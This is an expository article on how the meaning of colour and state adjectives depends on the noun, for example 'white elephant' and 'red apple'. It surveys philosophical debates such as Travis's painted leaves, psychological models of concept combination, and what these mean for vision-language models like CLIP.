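# How the Meaning of Colour and State Words Depends on the Noun, and What This Means for Vision-Language Systems

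## How the same attribute word changes with its noun

"White" describes a different colour in "white snow" than in "white elephant". Fresh snow reflects 85 to 90 percent of visible light (Knapp, 2018), and it looks white because it reflects all visible wavelengths equally (Live Science, *Why is snow white?*). A white elephant's skin is usually a soft reddish-brown that turns light pink when wet. Levin (2005), in *100*, described one with pale beige skin in a Sri Lankan national park, living in a herd of about 17 grey elephants. These skin colours are far from the white of snow, but English speakers are still correct to call the animal white.

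"White", "old" and "sliced" are attribute words: adjectives and participles that name a property. The noun names the kind of object that has the property, and the two together form an attribute-object pair. An attribute word shows noun dependence when what it refers to changes with the noun. Linguists, philosophers and psychologists have studied this, and it is a practical problem for engineers who build vision-language models, which are trained to relate text and images. A model that has processed thousands of photographs of white shirts and white walls still has to determine whether "white" applies to a beige-pink animal.

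"White elephant" can also mean a possession that is expensive to keep and of little use to its owner. (The sacred elephants of Southeast Asian courts could not be used for work, and according to one story, kings gave them to nobles they wanted to ruin.) A half-empty stadium can be a white elephant whatever colour its walls are. The ambiguity is in the whole phrase, so an image search for the animal that returns stadiums has used the wrong sense of the phrase, which is a different error from misjudging a colour.

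### Four kinds of noun dependence

The noun sometimes changes which shade a colour word refers to. Red hair ranges from deep burgundy through bright copper to burnt orange, but a tomato the colour of copper hair would look unripe to most shoppers. In *From Red Wine to Red Tomato* (2017), Misra, Gupta and Hebert used a similar contrast to object to single-attribute classifiers, programs that give a yes or no for one label, such as "red", whatever the object. Red in wine looks very different from red in a tomato or a car. "Red" may be a broad word that covers one wide band of colour, with hair and tomatoes in different parts of it, but a band wide enough to include copper hair would also include many things we call orange. The listener would still need to know which part of the band goes with which noun.

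In other cases the shade can stay the same while the part it describes changes. Kennedy and McNally (2008), in *Color, Context, and Compositionality*, imagine a speaker who holds up an apple and calls it completely red, and a second speaker who objects that it is red only on the outside. The second speaker is right about the flesh, but in ordinary talk an apple counts as red because of its skin. A customer who asks for a red watermelon, by contrast, usually wants red flesh and does not mind that the rind is green. The apple's skin and the watermelon's flesh could be exactly the same red, but the noun determines which part the word describes.

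"Small" works differently again, because it compares an animal with others of its kind. As Misra and colleagues note, a small elephant is much larger than a small snake. To judge whether an elephant is small, one has to know both its size and how big elephants get. Colour words are slightly relative in this way too. The Sri Lankan elephant is pale *for an elephant*, and the grey herd around her makes the word easier to accept.

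The colour word in "white wine" is classificatory, meaning that it sorts things by a property that goes with the colour. The liquid is straw-yellow, yellow-green or yellow-gold, but it counts as white wine because winemakers ferment the juice without long contact with the grape skins. If they leave the juice of the same grapes on the skins for days or months, the result is called orange wine. Kennedy and McNally observe that such uses resist comparison. Someone who borrows a pen for its blue ink and finds that it writes black cannot sensibly ask for one that is "bluer". Classificatory use can also exclude things that appear to have the colour. Most of the horses that people call white are "grey" to a horse breeder, because they have dark skin under a coat that has turned white with age.

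One phrase can show several of these effects at once. "White elephant" involves a shift of shade and, arguably, a shift of standard, but it is also partly classificatory. In Burmese tradition, the animals are graded on their tusks, back, ears, eyes, toenails and tail as well as their skin, and a Thai term for them translates as "auspicious elephant". A learner that knew the right range of beiges would therefore still not match a court expert's judgement.

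People can use an attribute word differently even when the noun stays the same. *Discovering Attribute Shades of Meaning with the Crowd* (2015) deals with words that have several "shades" of meaning within one category of object. "Open", said of a shoe, may mean open at the toe or something else. People from different countries might also disagree about whether the object in a picture is blue. Neither case is noun dependence, but either could be mistaken for it in a dataset that pools many people's labels.

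### Meaning, typical colour and binding

Noun dependence is easy to confuse with typical colour and attribute binding. Typical colour is the colour a kind of object usually has, such as yellow for lemons or grey for elephants. Attribute binding means assigning each attribute in a scene or caption to the right object.

A hypothetical example helps to distinguish them. Three systems process a photograph of an elephant with pale beige skin standing beside a slate-grey jeep.

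Most of the elephant pictures used to train the first system showed royal white elephants. The system correctly classifies beige skin as white for an elephant, but it also gives white as the usual colour of elephants. Given the whole photograph, it cannot distinguish the caption "a white elephant beside a grey jeep" from "a grey elephant beside a white jeep".

The second system draws on word counts from a large body of text and correctly records that elephants are mostly grey. In the photograph, it assigns the jeep's grey to the elephant. Even when given a close-up of the elephant's skin, it does not label the skin "white", because its only standard for white is something like snow.

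The third system assigns each colour to the correct object, beige to the elephant and grey to the jeep. It also judges "white" by the whiteness of snow, so it rejects "white elephant". Because it was trained on picture books, it gives blue as the usual colour of elephants.

So a system can get the meaning, the typical colour or the binding right while getting the other two wrong. The photograph is a poor test of this because a system that wrongly answers that the elephant is grey may have relied on the usual colour of elephants or taken the colour from the jeep. If the jeep were green, the answer "grey" would suggest an error about typical colour, and "green" would suggest a binding error.

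*How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026), a study of image generators used as classifiers, includes pictures of fruit in natural and unnatural colours, which are relevant to typical colour. It also tests binding with scenes of two objects, where the correct caption takes a form such as "an orange carrot and another object" and the wrong caption gives the carrot its neighbour's attribute. Neither comparison tests whether "orange" refers to the same shade on a carrot as on a cat.

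*Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (Gomez-Villa, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues, 2025) compared the colour names that vision-language models gave to different 3D objects, including a cube, a sphere, a mug, a sofa and a teddy bear, each rendered in the same 957 colours. The names changed with the object. InternVL3 added a modifier such as "light" or "dark" in about 54 percent of its answers for sofas and 6.4 percent for cubes. Qwen2.5 used a core set of common colour names in 55 percent of its answers when the image was a plain colour chip and in 90 percent when it showed an object.

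Typical colour is unlikely to explain InternVL3's gap, since neither sofas nor cubes have much of a typical colour. Gomez-Villa and colleagues suspect that training data tie certain colour names to certain objects. Shading may also contribute, since a sofa's folds and cushions catch the light unevenly while a cube's faces are flat. The experiment shows that these models' colour naming varies with the object, but not whether people would name the colours of the same sofa and cube in the same way as the models.

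### How a vision-language model scores a caption

Most of the systems in this field represent words and pictures as embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred of them, that stands for a word, a phrase or an image. One can think of it as an arrow in a space with that many dimensions. The usual similarity score for two embeddings u and v is the cosine of the angle between the arrows:

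cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the matching entries of the two lists and adds up the results, and the bottom is the product of the two arrows' lengths. The score is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite.

CLIP is a widely used vision-language model that puts images and captions into one such space. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. It has one encoder for images and one for text, each a network that turns its input into an embedding. A training batch of N images and their N captions has N² possible image-caption pairs, of which N are real. Training adjusts both encoders so that the real pairs score high and the other N² − N score low. Radford and colleagues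 used batches of 32,768 images and their captions, so each batch had more than a billion possible pairs.

CLIP's developers first tried to train a model to predict the exact words of each caption, but switched to matching whole captions with images because it was far more efficient. This training doesn't show CLIP which word of a caption belongs to which patch of the image. If a caption mentions a white elephant and no other caption in the batch mentions an elephant, CLIP may be able to match it to its picture using the word "elephant" and ignoring "white".

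To classify a new image, a user writes candidate captions, often with the template "A photo of a {label}", and picks the one with the highest score. CLIP can also turn the scores into probabilities by multiplying them by a constant learned in training (at most 100) and applying the softmax function. The multiplication can turn a small difference in score into a large difference in probability. In an invented example, a picture of a pale elephant scores 0.29 with "a photo of a white elephant" and 0.27 with "a photo of a grey elephant". With a constant of 100, "white" gets a probability of about 88 percent.

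The text encoder returns one embedding for the whole caption, so the noun can affect what "white" contributes. Radford and colleagues describe how context can clarify a noun. "Boxer" alone could mean an athlete or a dog, and they found that the longer template "A photo of a {label}, a type of pet" helped with pictures of pets. In principle, "elephant" could adjust the meaning of "white" in the same way. Only experiments can settle whether training on captions produces the right adjustment. The image encoder also returns a single embedding, however many objects the picture contains, which is one reason to worry about binding.

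In *A Conditional Probability Framework for Compositional Zero-shot Learning*, Wu, Lai and colleagues (2025) describe two ways in which an attribute depends on its object, and argue that systems which treat the two as independent overlook both. First, a young tree and a young dog look different, which is noun dependence in the sense used here. Second, "striped" goes with zebras and shirts but hardly with sky or water. This is close to typical colour but broader, since shirts can have stripes without stripes being usual for shirts. Their own system for recognising attribute-object pairs used CLIP, an old model by the field's standards but one that researchers still build on, as one of its two base networks.

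### Can a system learn "white" once and reuse it with any noun?

People can immediately imagine a blue elephant, the example that opens Misra and colleagues' paper, without ever having seen one. Presumably they combine what they know of blue with what they know of elephants. A system that could do the same would not need to learn every pair from examples, which quickly run out. The photograph collection that Misra and colleagues used has 115 attributes and 245 objects, which makes 28,175 possible pairs, but its roughly 53,000 photographs cover only 1,992 of them, about 7 percent. Many of the missing pairs, such as "peeled elephant", are nonsense, but others are meaningful.

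"Learn once and reuse" can mean two things, however. In the strict sense, a system uses the same test for white every time, and the noun only identifies which thing to test. The white elephant is already a problem for this, because a test strict enough to describe snow excludes the elephant, and loosening it to include the elephant would also include beige walls. In the looser sense, a system stores one entry for "white" and learns, from some adjective-noun pairs, a general procedure for combining an entry with a noun to produce a test for that pair. It can then apply the procedure to new pairs. Misra and colleagues set out to build something of this kind, on the hunch that a modifier should act similarly on similar things, so that what "red" does to tomatoes is a better guide to berries than to cars.

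A fair test of either version has to include nouns that change what the attribute word means. Both versions predict that a system trained on white walls will recognise a white shirt. But suppose a system has processed many white things and many elephants, but no white elephants. If it then accepts a beige elephant as white and rejects a beige wall, the strict version cannot explain the result.

The looser version will probably work better for some kinds of noun dependence than for others. Shades may carry over between similar objects, as Misra and colleagues hoped, and a system could work out a standard for "small" from the usual size of the animal. White wine is harder, because examples of white shirts, walls and horses don't show that "white", for wine, depends on what the winemaker did with the grape skins. A learner would have to get that from wine itself or from text about it.

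## What linguists and philosophers say about colour adjectives

Linguists and philosophers who study meaning have long assumed that speakers have a general procedure for combining "white" with a noun, much like the one Misra and colleagues wanted a machine to learn. The assumption rests on compositionality, the principle that a phrase's meaning depends on what its parts mean and how grammar combines them. Szabó (2008), in *The Case for Compositionality*, points out that people always take the principle to end with an unspoken "that's all". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality in Language*, the meaning of a sentence in a compositional language cannot depend directly on the speaker's intentions or on earlier remarks in the conversation.

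The logician Richard Montague gave the principle a formal version, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) in roughly this form:

m(F(e₁, …, eₖ)) = G(m(e₁), …, m(eₖ))

Here e₁ to eₖ are the parts, F is the grammatical rule that joins them, and m assigns each expression its meaning. Every rule F must have a corresponding operation G that takes the meanings of the parts and returns the meaning of the whole. For "black dog", F puts an adjective before a noun, and G has to turn the meanings of "black" and "dog" into the meaning of the phrase.

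The usual argument for compositionality is that people understand phrases they have never come across before. They must work these out from something they already know, most plausibly the meanings of the words and the rules of grammar. Understanding also follows patterns. For example, anyone who understands "black dog" and "white cat" can presumably understand "black cat" and "white dog". Neither argument rules out exceptions. It isn't obvious that everyone who understands "within an hour" and "without a watch" can make sense of "within a watch". But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats both arguments as reasonably strong evidence that natural languages are by and large compositional.

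However, the principle puts very few limits on G. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, one can recast any theory of meaning as compositional, provided the meanings are abstract enough. So facts about white elephants can be evidence against a particular proposal about what "white" means and what G does with it, but not against the principle itself.

For colour words, the usual proposal has been that they are intersective adjectives. "Black" stands for the set of black things, "dog" stands for the set of dogs, and G takes the overlap:

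m(black dog) = m(black) ∩ m(dog)

This is about the simplest possible rule of combination, which is one reason it became the default. It also explains how people understand new pairs, since anyone who can recognise black things and dogs can recognise a black dog without having seen one before. And it gets many inferences right. If Rex is a black dog and a pet, then Rex is a black pet. The same pattern fails for "skilful", because a skilful surgeon who plays the violin may play it badly, and for "small", because a small elephant is not a small animal. Richard (1998), in *Compositionality*, uses "black dog" as an example of a phrase whose meaning comes entirely from its parts and its syntax, and Wittenberg used colour words as the intersective class in experiments on how people check a phrase against a picture.

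"White" is harder for the intersective analysis to explain, because white wine is a liquid but, unlike milk, it isn't a white liquid. A defender of the analysis might answer that "white wine" is a compound, a name that speakers learn whole. Kennedy and McNally think this is true of "green pepper", which can name a type of pepper as well as describe any pepper that is green. To avoid compounds, they concentrate on sentences such as "The leaves are green", where the adjective and the noun are separate. The best-known challenge to the standard view uses the same sentence.

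### Pia's painted leaves

In 1997 the philosopher Charles Travis told a story about Pia, whose Japanese maple has russet leaves. She believes that leaves should be green, so she paints them and remarks, correctly, that they are now green. Later, a botanist friend phones, looking for green leaves for a study of green-leaf chemistry. Pia answers that the leaves on her tree are green and that the friend can have them. Travis holds that what she says this time is false.

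His argument needs five premises:

1. Pia uses the same sentence both times, in effect "The leaves are green".
2. She is talking about the same leaves, and they don't change between the two remarks.
3. The first remark is true and the second is false.
4. No word in the sentence is ambiguous, and none of them switches what it stands for from one occasion to the next, as "I" and "now" do.
5. The meanings of the words, together with the grammar, settle what the leaves have to be like for the sentence to be true.

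These claims cannot all be true. If the words and grammar settle the conditions for truth, and the words mean the same thing both times, then the same leaves should make both remarks true or both false. Travis denies that words and grammar settle these conditions. He holds that a sentence's meaning imposes at most some necessary conditions on its truth, and that the rest depend on the occasion on which it is used. He makes the same point about other words. For example, whether a squash ball counts as round when it flattens against the wall depends on why someone is asking.

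Vagueness doesn't explain why the meaning of "green" shifts in Travis's story, because the shift would remain however bright a green Pia's paint was. The noun doesn't explain it either, since it is "leaves" both times. The story still matters for noun dependence because whatever lets "green" shift between Pia and the botanist might also let it shift between a leaf and a traffic light. Most replies to Travis offer some explanation of what allows the shift.

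### Denying that the second remark is false

R. M. Sainsbury replied in 2001 that both remarks are true, because "green" is so unspecific that paint is enough to make the leaves green. He argues that people think Pia has told the botanist something false only because they tend to assume that the leaves must be green in one particular way.

This would save the whole standard view, but it asks people to give up a firm judgement. Kennedy and McNally, and every native speaker they consulted, found it very hard to deny that Pia's answer to the botanist is false. Ziółkowski and Zyglewicz note in *Truth-conditional variability of color ascriptions* that ordinary speakers' judgements in experiments also support Travis. A follower of Sainsbury could still say that these people are judging whether Pia was helpful rather than whether her answer was true. Rothschild and Segal (2009) have a good answer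 to such moves in *Indexical Predicates*. If speakers' judgements about truth are such poor evidence of what sentences mean, they argue, it is hard to see how anyone could check a theory of meaning.

### A hidden slot for the relevant part

Szabó (2001), in *Adjectives in context*, keeps Travis's judgements and looks for something inside "green" that can vary. He starts from "good", which seems incomplete without some answer to the question "good as what?". "Skilful" is similar, since one can be skilful as a violinist and hopeless as a linguist. Szabó argues that most adjectives have gaps of this sort for context to fill, and that colour adjectives have two of them. In Kennedy and McNally's notation, the meaning of "green" is

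λP λC λx. green(P)(C)(x)

The λs mark what must be specified before "green" yields something true or false: an object x, a part P of that object, and a comparison class C, the group of things we compare the object with. When Pia admires her work, P is the surface of the leaves, which is green. When she talks to the botanist, P is the whole leaf, including the inside, and most of the leaf is not green.

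This idea is attractive as an account of noun dependence because a noun could help to fill both gaps. "Apple" would suggest the skin as the part and "watermelon" the flesh. The comparison class would account for some differences in shade. Rothschild and Segal observe that an apple only as red as a typical sunburnt face might be called pink. The beige-skinned elephant in Sri Lanka would count as white compared with other elephants, but not compared with snowfields.

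But the slot for the part doesn't solve the problem that Szabó designed it for. Suppose Pia soaks her leaves in a dye that turns them green all the way through. Every part of every leaf is now green, but as Kennedy and McNally point out, the botanist would have just as much reason to complain. She wanted leaves that were green because of their chemistry, and no choice of P will express that.

Rothschild and Segal doubt that the slots exist. A phrase such as "every man" can usually control a hidden variable in the grammar. For example, "Every man faced an enemy" can mean that each man faced his own enemy. They describe a cube with a sentence written on each face, giving that face's colour. If "red" had a slot for the part, "Each face says the cube is red" should be able to mean that each face says the cube is red *on that face*, but it can't. They also describe a shopper who asks a greengrocer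 for red fruit and is happy with either apples or blood oranges. No single value of P, skin or flesh, covers both. The cube example seems less damaging than the fruit. Context could fill a gap in a word's meaning that the grammar can't reach, but some value has to go into the gap, and for the mixed fruit it isn't clear what that would be.

### "Red" as a word like "that"

Rothschild and Segal's own proposal has no slots. They treat "red" as an indexical, a word whose reference depends on the occasion of use, like "I" or "that". Each use gets an index i for its context:

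redᵢ is true of x in context cᵢ if and only if x is red by the standards of cᵢ

In one example from this literature, a watermelon has a green rind and red flesh. A customer asks a greengrocer for a red watermelon, and the greengrocer truly says of this one, "It's red." An artist paints the same watermelon, uncut, next to a red-skinned apple, and truly says that the apple is red and the watermelon isn't. What "red" applies to has changed with the context, as what "that" refers to changes when the speaker points at something else. Once the context fixes what counts as red, the meaning of the sentence follows compositionally from its parts.

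(One could instead give "red" a single literal meaning, such as red over most of the visible surface, and treat the greengrocer as speaking loosely. Rothschild and Segal know of nobody who defends this in print, and they see no evidence yet for a dividing line between literal and loose uses that would make it work.)

In Rothschild and Segal's theory, two things of exactly the same colour need not both count as red in the same conversation. A single use of "red", they say, may cover certain sunburns but not tiles of an identical colour. By the same reasoning, the set of white things in a conversation could include a beige elephant but not a beige wall. The intersective formula would then hold for white elephants, since they would again be the overlap of the white things and the elephants. However, the formula would no longer help anyone learn the word "white", because they would have to know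 that a beige thing was an elephant before they could decide whether it belonged in the set of white things.

Kennedy and McNally object that the indexical theory allows "green" to mean too many things. If two leaves are exactly the same green, but leaf A is painted and leaf B is naturally green, then "Leaf A is painted green, but leaf B isn't" is true and useful. If a context could set the standard for "green" to *painted green*, then "Leaf A is green but leaf B isn't" should be able to mean the same thing, but to Kennedy and McNally it sounds plainly false. If leaf A is the natural one and leaf B the painted one, the same sentence can be true, just as the botanist would use it. So "green" can mean naturally green but apparently can't mean artificially green, and the theory doesn't explain why.

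Kennedy and McNally report a reply from Rothschild, who imagines an artist who has painted grey paper leaves to match a pile of real ones. The wind mixes the piles, and she has to sort them again. Rothschild argues that she could hold up a painted leaf and a real one and tell her assistant that the first is green and the second isn't. Kennedy and McNally are not fully convinced, and they add that even if he is right, the example works only because the artist is using "green" to sort things into kinds, which is central to their own account.

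Their further argument concerns traffic signals. Signal A has a black body and its red light is on. Signal B has a red body and its green light is on. "Signal A is red, and so is signal B" sounds odd, much as it would to say that a building is a bank and so is a strip of grass by the river. If "red" just meant "red in some way or other", the sentence should be fine. This also counts against Sainsbury, whose account needs "green" to be general in the same way. But it seems to conflict with the example of the shopper, whose "red fruit" covered both apples and blood oranges. One way to reconcile the examples is to say that the shopper cares only about how the fruit looks, inside or out, because it has to match a tablecloth, while the signal sentence mixes a "red" that describes a painted surface with a "red" that means "stop".

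### Two meanings of "green"

Kennedy and McNally reject the premise that no word in Pia's sentence is ambiguous. They argue that "green" has both a gradable meaning, on which things can be more or less green, and a classificatory one, on which a thing is either green or not. Pia has the gradable meaning in mind when she admires her maple, while the botanist wants leaves that are green in the classificatory sense.

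Their evidence comes from words such as "greener". In a new version of the story, Pia has a pile of painted leaves and a pile of naturally green ones, both in assorted shades. An artist can say of leaves from either pile that some are greener than others, too green, or not green enough. The botanist can point at the painted pile and say that those leaves are not green. But she can't justify her choice by saying that the natural leaves are "greener" if she means only that they grew that way. Once she makes a comparison, everyone takes her to be talking about how the leaves look, whether they are painted or naturally green.

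Similarly, someone explaining the difference between a traffic signal showing red and one showing green would hardly call the first "redder". Hansen and Chemla (2015), in *Color Adjectives, Standards and Thresholds*, give the example of beaches. A blue flag marks a beach that has met an international standard for cleanliness, so "This beach is blue" can mean that the beach has passed, but a beach that passed by a wider margin would not be bluer.

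According to Kennedy and McNally, a classificatory colour has to be a sign of something else that the speaker cares about. It doesn't have to be natural, since the red of a signal is classificatory but man-made. A natural colour can also fail to be classificatory. The blue of the sky doesn't sort skies into kinds, and people happily say that the sky is bluer than it was yesterday.

The botanist's "green" also can't be just a stricter version of the ordinary one, requiring every part of the leaf to be green. "Flat" is strict in this way, but it allows comparisons. Two people can agree that one tabletop is flat and another isn't, and still say that the first is flatter. If the botanist's "green" were only stricter, she should also be able to use "greener" in her sense of the word, and she can't.

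The gradable meaning itself has two versions. Colour quantity is how much of the thing has the colour, and colour quality is how close the colour comes to a central example, or prototype, of it. Modifiers pull the two apart. Hansen and Chemla describe a leaf that is too yellowish to be perfectly green but is completely green, and another that is only 90 percent green but perfectly green where it is green at all. "Half green" can only be about quantity, and "somewhat green", according to Kennedy and McNally, only about quality. So "The leaves are green" has three possible sets of truth conditions, with x standing for the leaves:

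- classificatory: Pᵢ(x) ∧ cor(Pᵢ, green)
- quantity: quant(green)(x) ≥ standard
- quality: qual(green)(x) ≥ standard

The last two work like "tall", in that the leaves count as green if their measurement on a scale reaches a standard that the context sets. Szabó's Pᵢ was a part of the object, but in the classificatory formula it is a property. The leaves must have this property, and it must correlate ("cor") with the colour green. For leaves, the property might be growing on a plant that will produce more leaves of the same colour; for a signal, showing drivers whether to stop or go; and for a pen, writing in a certain ink.

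Kennedy and McNally say in a footnote that features of the object under discussion determine Pᵢ, so "green" gets a different Pᵢ for traffic lights than for leaves. The colour word contributes a fixed pattern, *has whatever property goes with green here*, and the kind of object the noun names supplies the property. They also assume that the object has to show the colour in some place at some time, but they allow the place and time to vary. A leaf that is green in the botanist's sense can turn brown with age or be painted red and still count as green in that sense.

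White wine tests that assumption. The property is easy to name, since it lies in how the winemaker treats the grape skins. But the wine is straw-yellow, so the property correlates with being white, as the formula requires, only if "white" includes straw-yellow. Presumably it does because the other common kind of wine is red, and the formula has no way to represent that contrast. The question of which shades count as white therefore arises again within the classificatory meaning.

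The quality scale leaves a similar question open. Kennedy and McNally measure closeness to "the appropriate prototype" without saying whether the prototype can change with the noun. It may not need to change for white elephants. The prototype could remain the white of snow, with a lower standard for how close an elephant's colour must be to it. An elephant as white as snow, if there were one, would then be the whitest elephant, which seems right. But hair the colour of a ripe tomato is arguably not a better example of what people mean by "a redhead" than copper hair is. If so, the prototype has to change for red hair.

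Nat Hansen offers a counterexample to Kennedy and McNally. Pia cuts one painted leaf and one natural leaf into many pieces, mixes them, and glues them back together into two leaves. She can then say that one is greener than the other, meaning that more of it is naturally green. This compares the leaves in the botanist's sense of "green", which should be impossible on Kennedy and McNally's account.

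Kennedy and McNally accept that Pia could say this. They answer that "green" is still all-or-nothing for each piece, and that the listener builds a scale by counting pieces, so the degrees come from the leaf and its parts. They admit that they can't say how the grammar does this. The answer is reasonable, but it weakens their main test. If listeners can borrow a scale from the object, then the oddness of "greener" when the botanist says it shows only that no suitable scale was available. Kennedy and McNally do find some support for the ambiguity in other adjectives, since "French", "musical" and "wooden" show much the same split. A table is either wooden or not, while one actor's performance can be more wooden than another's.

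### Is the noun ambiguous instead?

The philosopher Agustín Vicente agrees that Pia's sentence is ambiguous but attributes the ambiguity to the noun "leaves". On his view, which Ziółkowski and Zyglewicz set out in detail, a noun carries a rich body of information about its objects, and different contexts bring out different aspects of it. "Leaves" can mean leaves as they look or leaves as they are, and Pia's painted leaves are green in the first sense and russet in the second. Vicente expects this ambiguity wherever a property has a causal link to the essence of the kind. Since a wall's colour normally has no such link, unlike a leaf's, speakers should disagree less about whether a wall is brown.

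If Vicente's theory were right, "green" could keep one meaning throughout, and the differences between nouns would follow from what people know about leaves and walls. The theory also predicts that if Pia says only "These are green", the difference between the two contexts should disappear, because the sentence has no noun to be ambiguous. Ziółkowski and Zyglewicz tested this and found that the difference remained. Listeners may have supplied the word "leaves" mentally, which would be consistent with Vicente's theory. A follow-up memory test found no evidence that they did, but it was too indirect to rule this out.

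### Which parts count, and how much of them

Kennedy and McNally agree with Szabó that the part of the object plays some role, since something has to explain why the two speakers disagree about whether the apple is completely red. But neither they nor Szabó says in general which parts a given phrase covers.

Some patterns are fairly clear. A yellow peach can have yellow skin, yellow flesh or both, but whichever part the speaker means should be yellow all over. An entirely red chair can be bare wood inside, so even "entirely" applies only to the parts one could see. Which parts count depends on the adjective as well as the noun. If an apple is completely red and sweet, it is red on the outside and sweet all the way through, because people see the skin and taste the flesh.

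Word order can also affect what a colour adjective means. In Italian, "una penna rossa", with the adjective after the noun, can mean a pen that is red on the outside or one with red ink. "Una rossa penna", a slightly elevated phrase with the adjective first, can only mean a pen that is red on the outside. An uncut watermelon with red flesh can be called "un'anguria rossa", but speakers accept "una rossa anguria" only once the watermelon is open and the flesh is visible. This is a difficulty for Rothschild and Segal, because if the conversation alone set the standard for "rossa", moving the word to the other side of the noun should make no difference.

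Hansen and Chemla discuss two proposals about how much of the relevant part must have the colour. Lenny Clapp (2012) argues that a colour word, like "spotted", has a minimum standard, so a small amount of red is enough for a thing to be red. McNally (2011) suggested that a thing is red if red is its predominant colour, which puts the standard somewhere in the middle of the scale. Both proposals would make the standard a fixed part of the word's meaning, the same for every kind of object, but Hansen and Chemla's participants disagreed with each other about where it lies.

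### What a learner would have to store

Ross (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and fake reefs*, notes that people's ability to understand new phrases is often used to argue that they build a phrase's meaning from the meanings of its parts. The theories above disagree about what the parts would have to contain. Suppose a learner who knows red apples and yellow grapefruit hears "red grapefruit" for the first time. The fruit has a yellowish rind and deep pink flesh.

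On Sainsbury's view, the learner needs one undemanding entry for "red", something like *red in some way or other*, with no information about nouns. The grapefruit counts as red because its flesh is red. A traffic signal with a red body and a green light would also count as red, so the learner needs a good deal of separate knowledge about what people usually expect when they ask for something red. The differences between nouns are part of this knowledge rather than part of the word's meaning.

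On Szabó's theory, a learner stores "red" with its two gaps. For each kind of object, the learner also stores which part usually counts and what range of colours the kind comes in. This is a lot to store, but much of it may carry over from one kind to another. Someone who knows that shoppers call a watermelon red because of its flesh could guess that the same is true of grapefruit, and that deep pink flesh may count as red when most grapefruit are yellow inside. Of the theories discussed here, Szabó's is the closest to the looser kind of reuse, with one entry and a general way of completing it.

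Rothschild and Segal put even less into the lexical entry for "red". On their account, a thing is red if it meets the conversation's standards for being red. They say that how a listener works out those standards is outside semantics. A learner could acquire that skill from examples, but their theory gives no reason to expect "red" to apply to grapefruit more as it does to watermelons than as it does to apples, or anything learned about "red" to help with "green".

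On Kennedy and McNally's account, a learner stores a prototype for each colour, the quantity and quality scales, and a classificatory pattern shared by all colour words. The learner can reuse all of these with new nouns, but not the correlated properties. If growers use "red grapefruit" as the name for a group of varieties, the learner has to find out about those varieties, and experience with red apples will not help. On Vicente's account, almost all the learning concerns the nouns. "Red" could be a single reusable entry, as long as the learner knew which aspects of a grapefruit a speaker might be talking about, though this would not explain why deep pink counts as red enough.

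Travis would expect any such list of entries to miss some uses. Each time someone asked for green leaves, even a learner that knew everything about how leaves look and why they are green would have to work out what that person wanted them for.

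## How people judge one colour word across different nouns

Much of the argument over Pia's leaves depends on a few people's judgements about a few sentences. Psychologists have instead asked groups of people to compare, rate or check colour phrases, and used the answers to test step-by-step models of how an adjective changes a noun's meaning.

### How red is "red"?

In 1976 the psychologists Henry Halff, Andrew Ortony and Richard Anderson gave 19 people 19 sentences, each mentioning a red object. The subjects compared each object with all the others and judged whether it was redder, less red, or could be equally red. Smith, Osherson and colleagues (1988), in *Combining Prototypes*, cite the study as evidence that an apple's red is redder than a brick's but less red than a fire engine's.

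If "red" called up one exact shade in each sentence, the 19 reds would be points on a line, and "equally red" would carry over from pair to pair. Whenever A equalled B and B equalled C, A would equal C. The answers fitted intervals better, with this rule for comparing them:

A is redder than B if and only if the lowest red in A's interval is above the highest red in B's.

When the intervals for two objects overlap, the objects could be equally red. For example, on an invented scale of redness, red bricks might cover 20 to 30, apples 45 to 60 and fire engines 75 to 85. A red shirt could be almost any red, so it might cover 25 to 80. The shirt could then be as red as a brick, an apple or a fire engine, even though every fire engine on this scale is redder than every apple, and every apple is redder than every brick.

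This pattern also shows that the intervals differ in width. If they all had the same width, the gap between the brick's interval and the fire engine's would be wider than the apple's interval, and therefore too wide for the shirt's interval to reach both. Halff, Ortony and Anderson found that their subjects' answers were inconsistent with equal widths. Some sentences limited the red to a much narrower range than others, and the subjects also differed markedly from one another.

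The subjects had only sentences to go on, so it is hard to tell whether their answers reflect the colour word's meaning or the objects' typical colours. Someone who ranks a fire engine above a brick may just be reporting what colour fire engines and bricks usually are. They could give the same ranking even if they would call the same range of shades "red" for both.

### Building "red apple" from "apple"

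Smith and colleagues wanted to explain how people judge whether something is a good example of a phrase they may never have heard. They assumed that people store a prototype for each noun, a summary of what such things are usually like. In their selective modification model, the prototype for "apple" is a list of dimensions, such as colour and shape. Each dimension has a weight that reflects how well it distinguishes apples from other things. Each possible value, such as red or green, has a number of "votes" that reflects how common and noticeable it is in apples.

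The adjective "red" finds the colour dimension, moves all the colour votes to red, and raises the weight of colour. It leaves everything else alone. Smith and colleagues illustrate this with made-up numbers:

| Dimension | "Apple" | "Red apple" |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | weight 1: red 25, green 5 | weight 2: red 30 |
| Shape | weight 0.5: round 15, cylindrical 5 | unchanged |
| Texture | weight 0.25: smooth 25, rough 5 | unchanged |

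To judge a particular apple, the model compares its votes with those of the prototype. For each dimension it takes the votes they share, subtracts the votes that only one of them has, and multiplies by the weight:

similarity = Σ weight × (shared − only in prototype − only in object)

Take a real apple with 30 votes for red, 20 for round and 30 for smooth. Its similarity to "apple" is

1 × (25 − 5 − 5) + 0.5 × (15 − 5 − 5) + 0.25 × (25 − 5 − 5) = 21.25

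Its colour now matches "red apple" perfectly and counts double, so its similarity to that phrase is

2 × (30 − 0 − 0) + 2.5 + 3.75 = 66.25

A brown apple of the same shape and texture scores about −54 as an apple, −114 as a red apple and 66 as a brown apple.

These scores match people's judgements. People rate a red apple as a better example of "red apple" than of "apple", and the difference between "brown apple" and "apple" ratings is larger for a brown apple. Fuzzy logic, an older approach, lets things belong to a set to some degree and gives a combination the lower of its two parts' scores. Under that rule, a brown apple could never be a better example of "brown apple" than of "apple".

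Smith and colleagues also tested the model with votes taken from people instead of invented ones. Thirty students listed the properties of 15 fruits, and another 30 did the same for 15 vegetables. Thirty more rated how good an example each item was of phrases such as "red vegetable" and "long fruit". Across the four vegetable phrases, the model's predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.88 on average. To get this fit, Smith and colleagues had to multiply the weight of the adjective's dimension by about eight.

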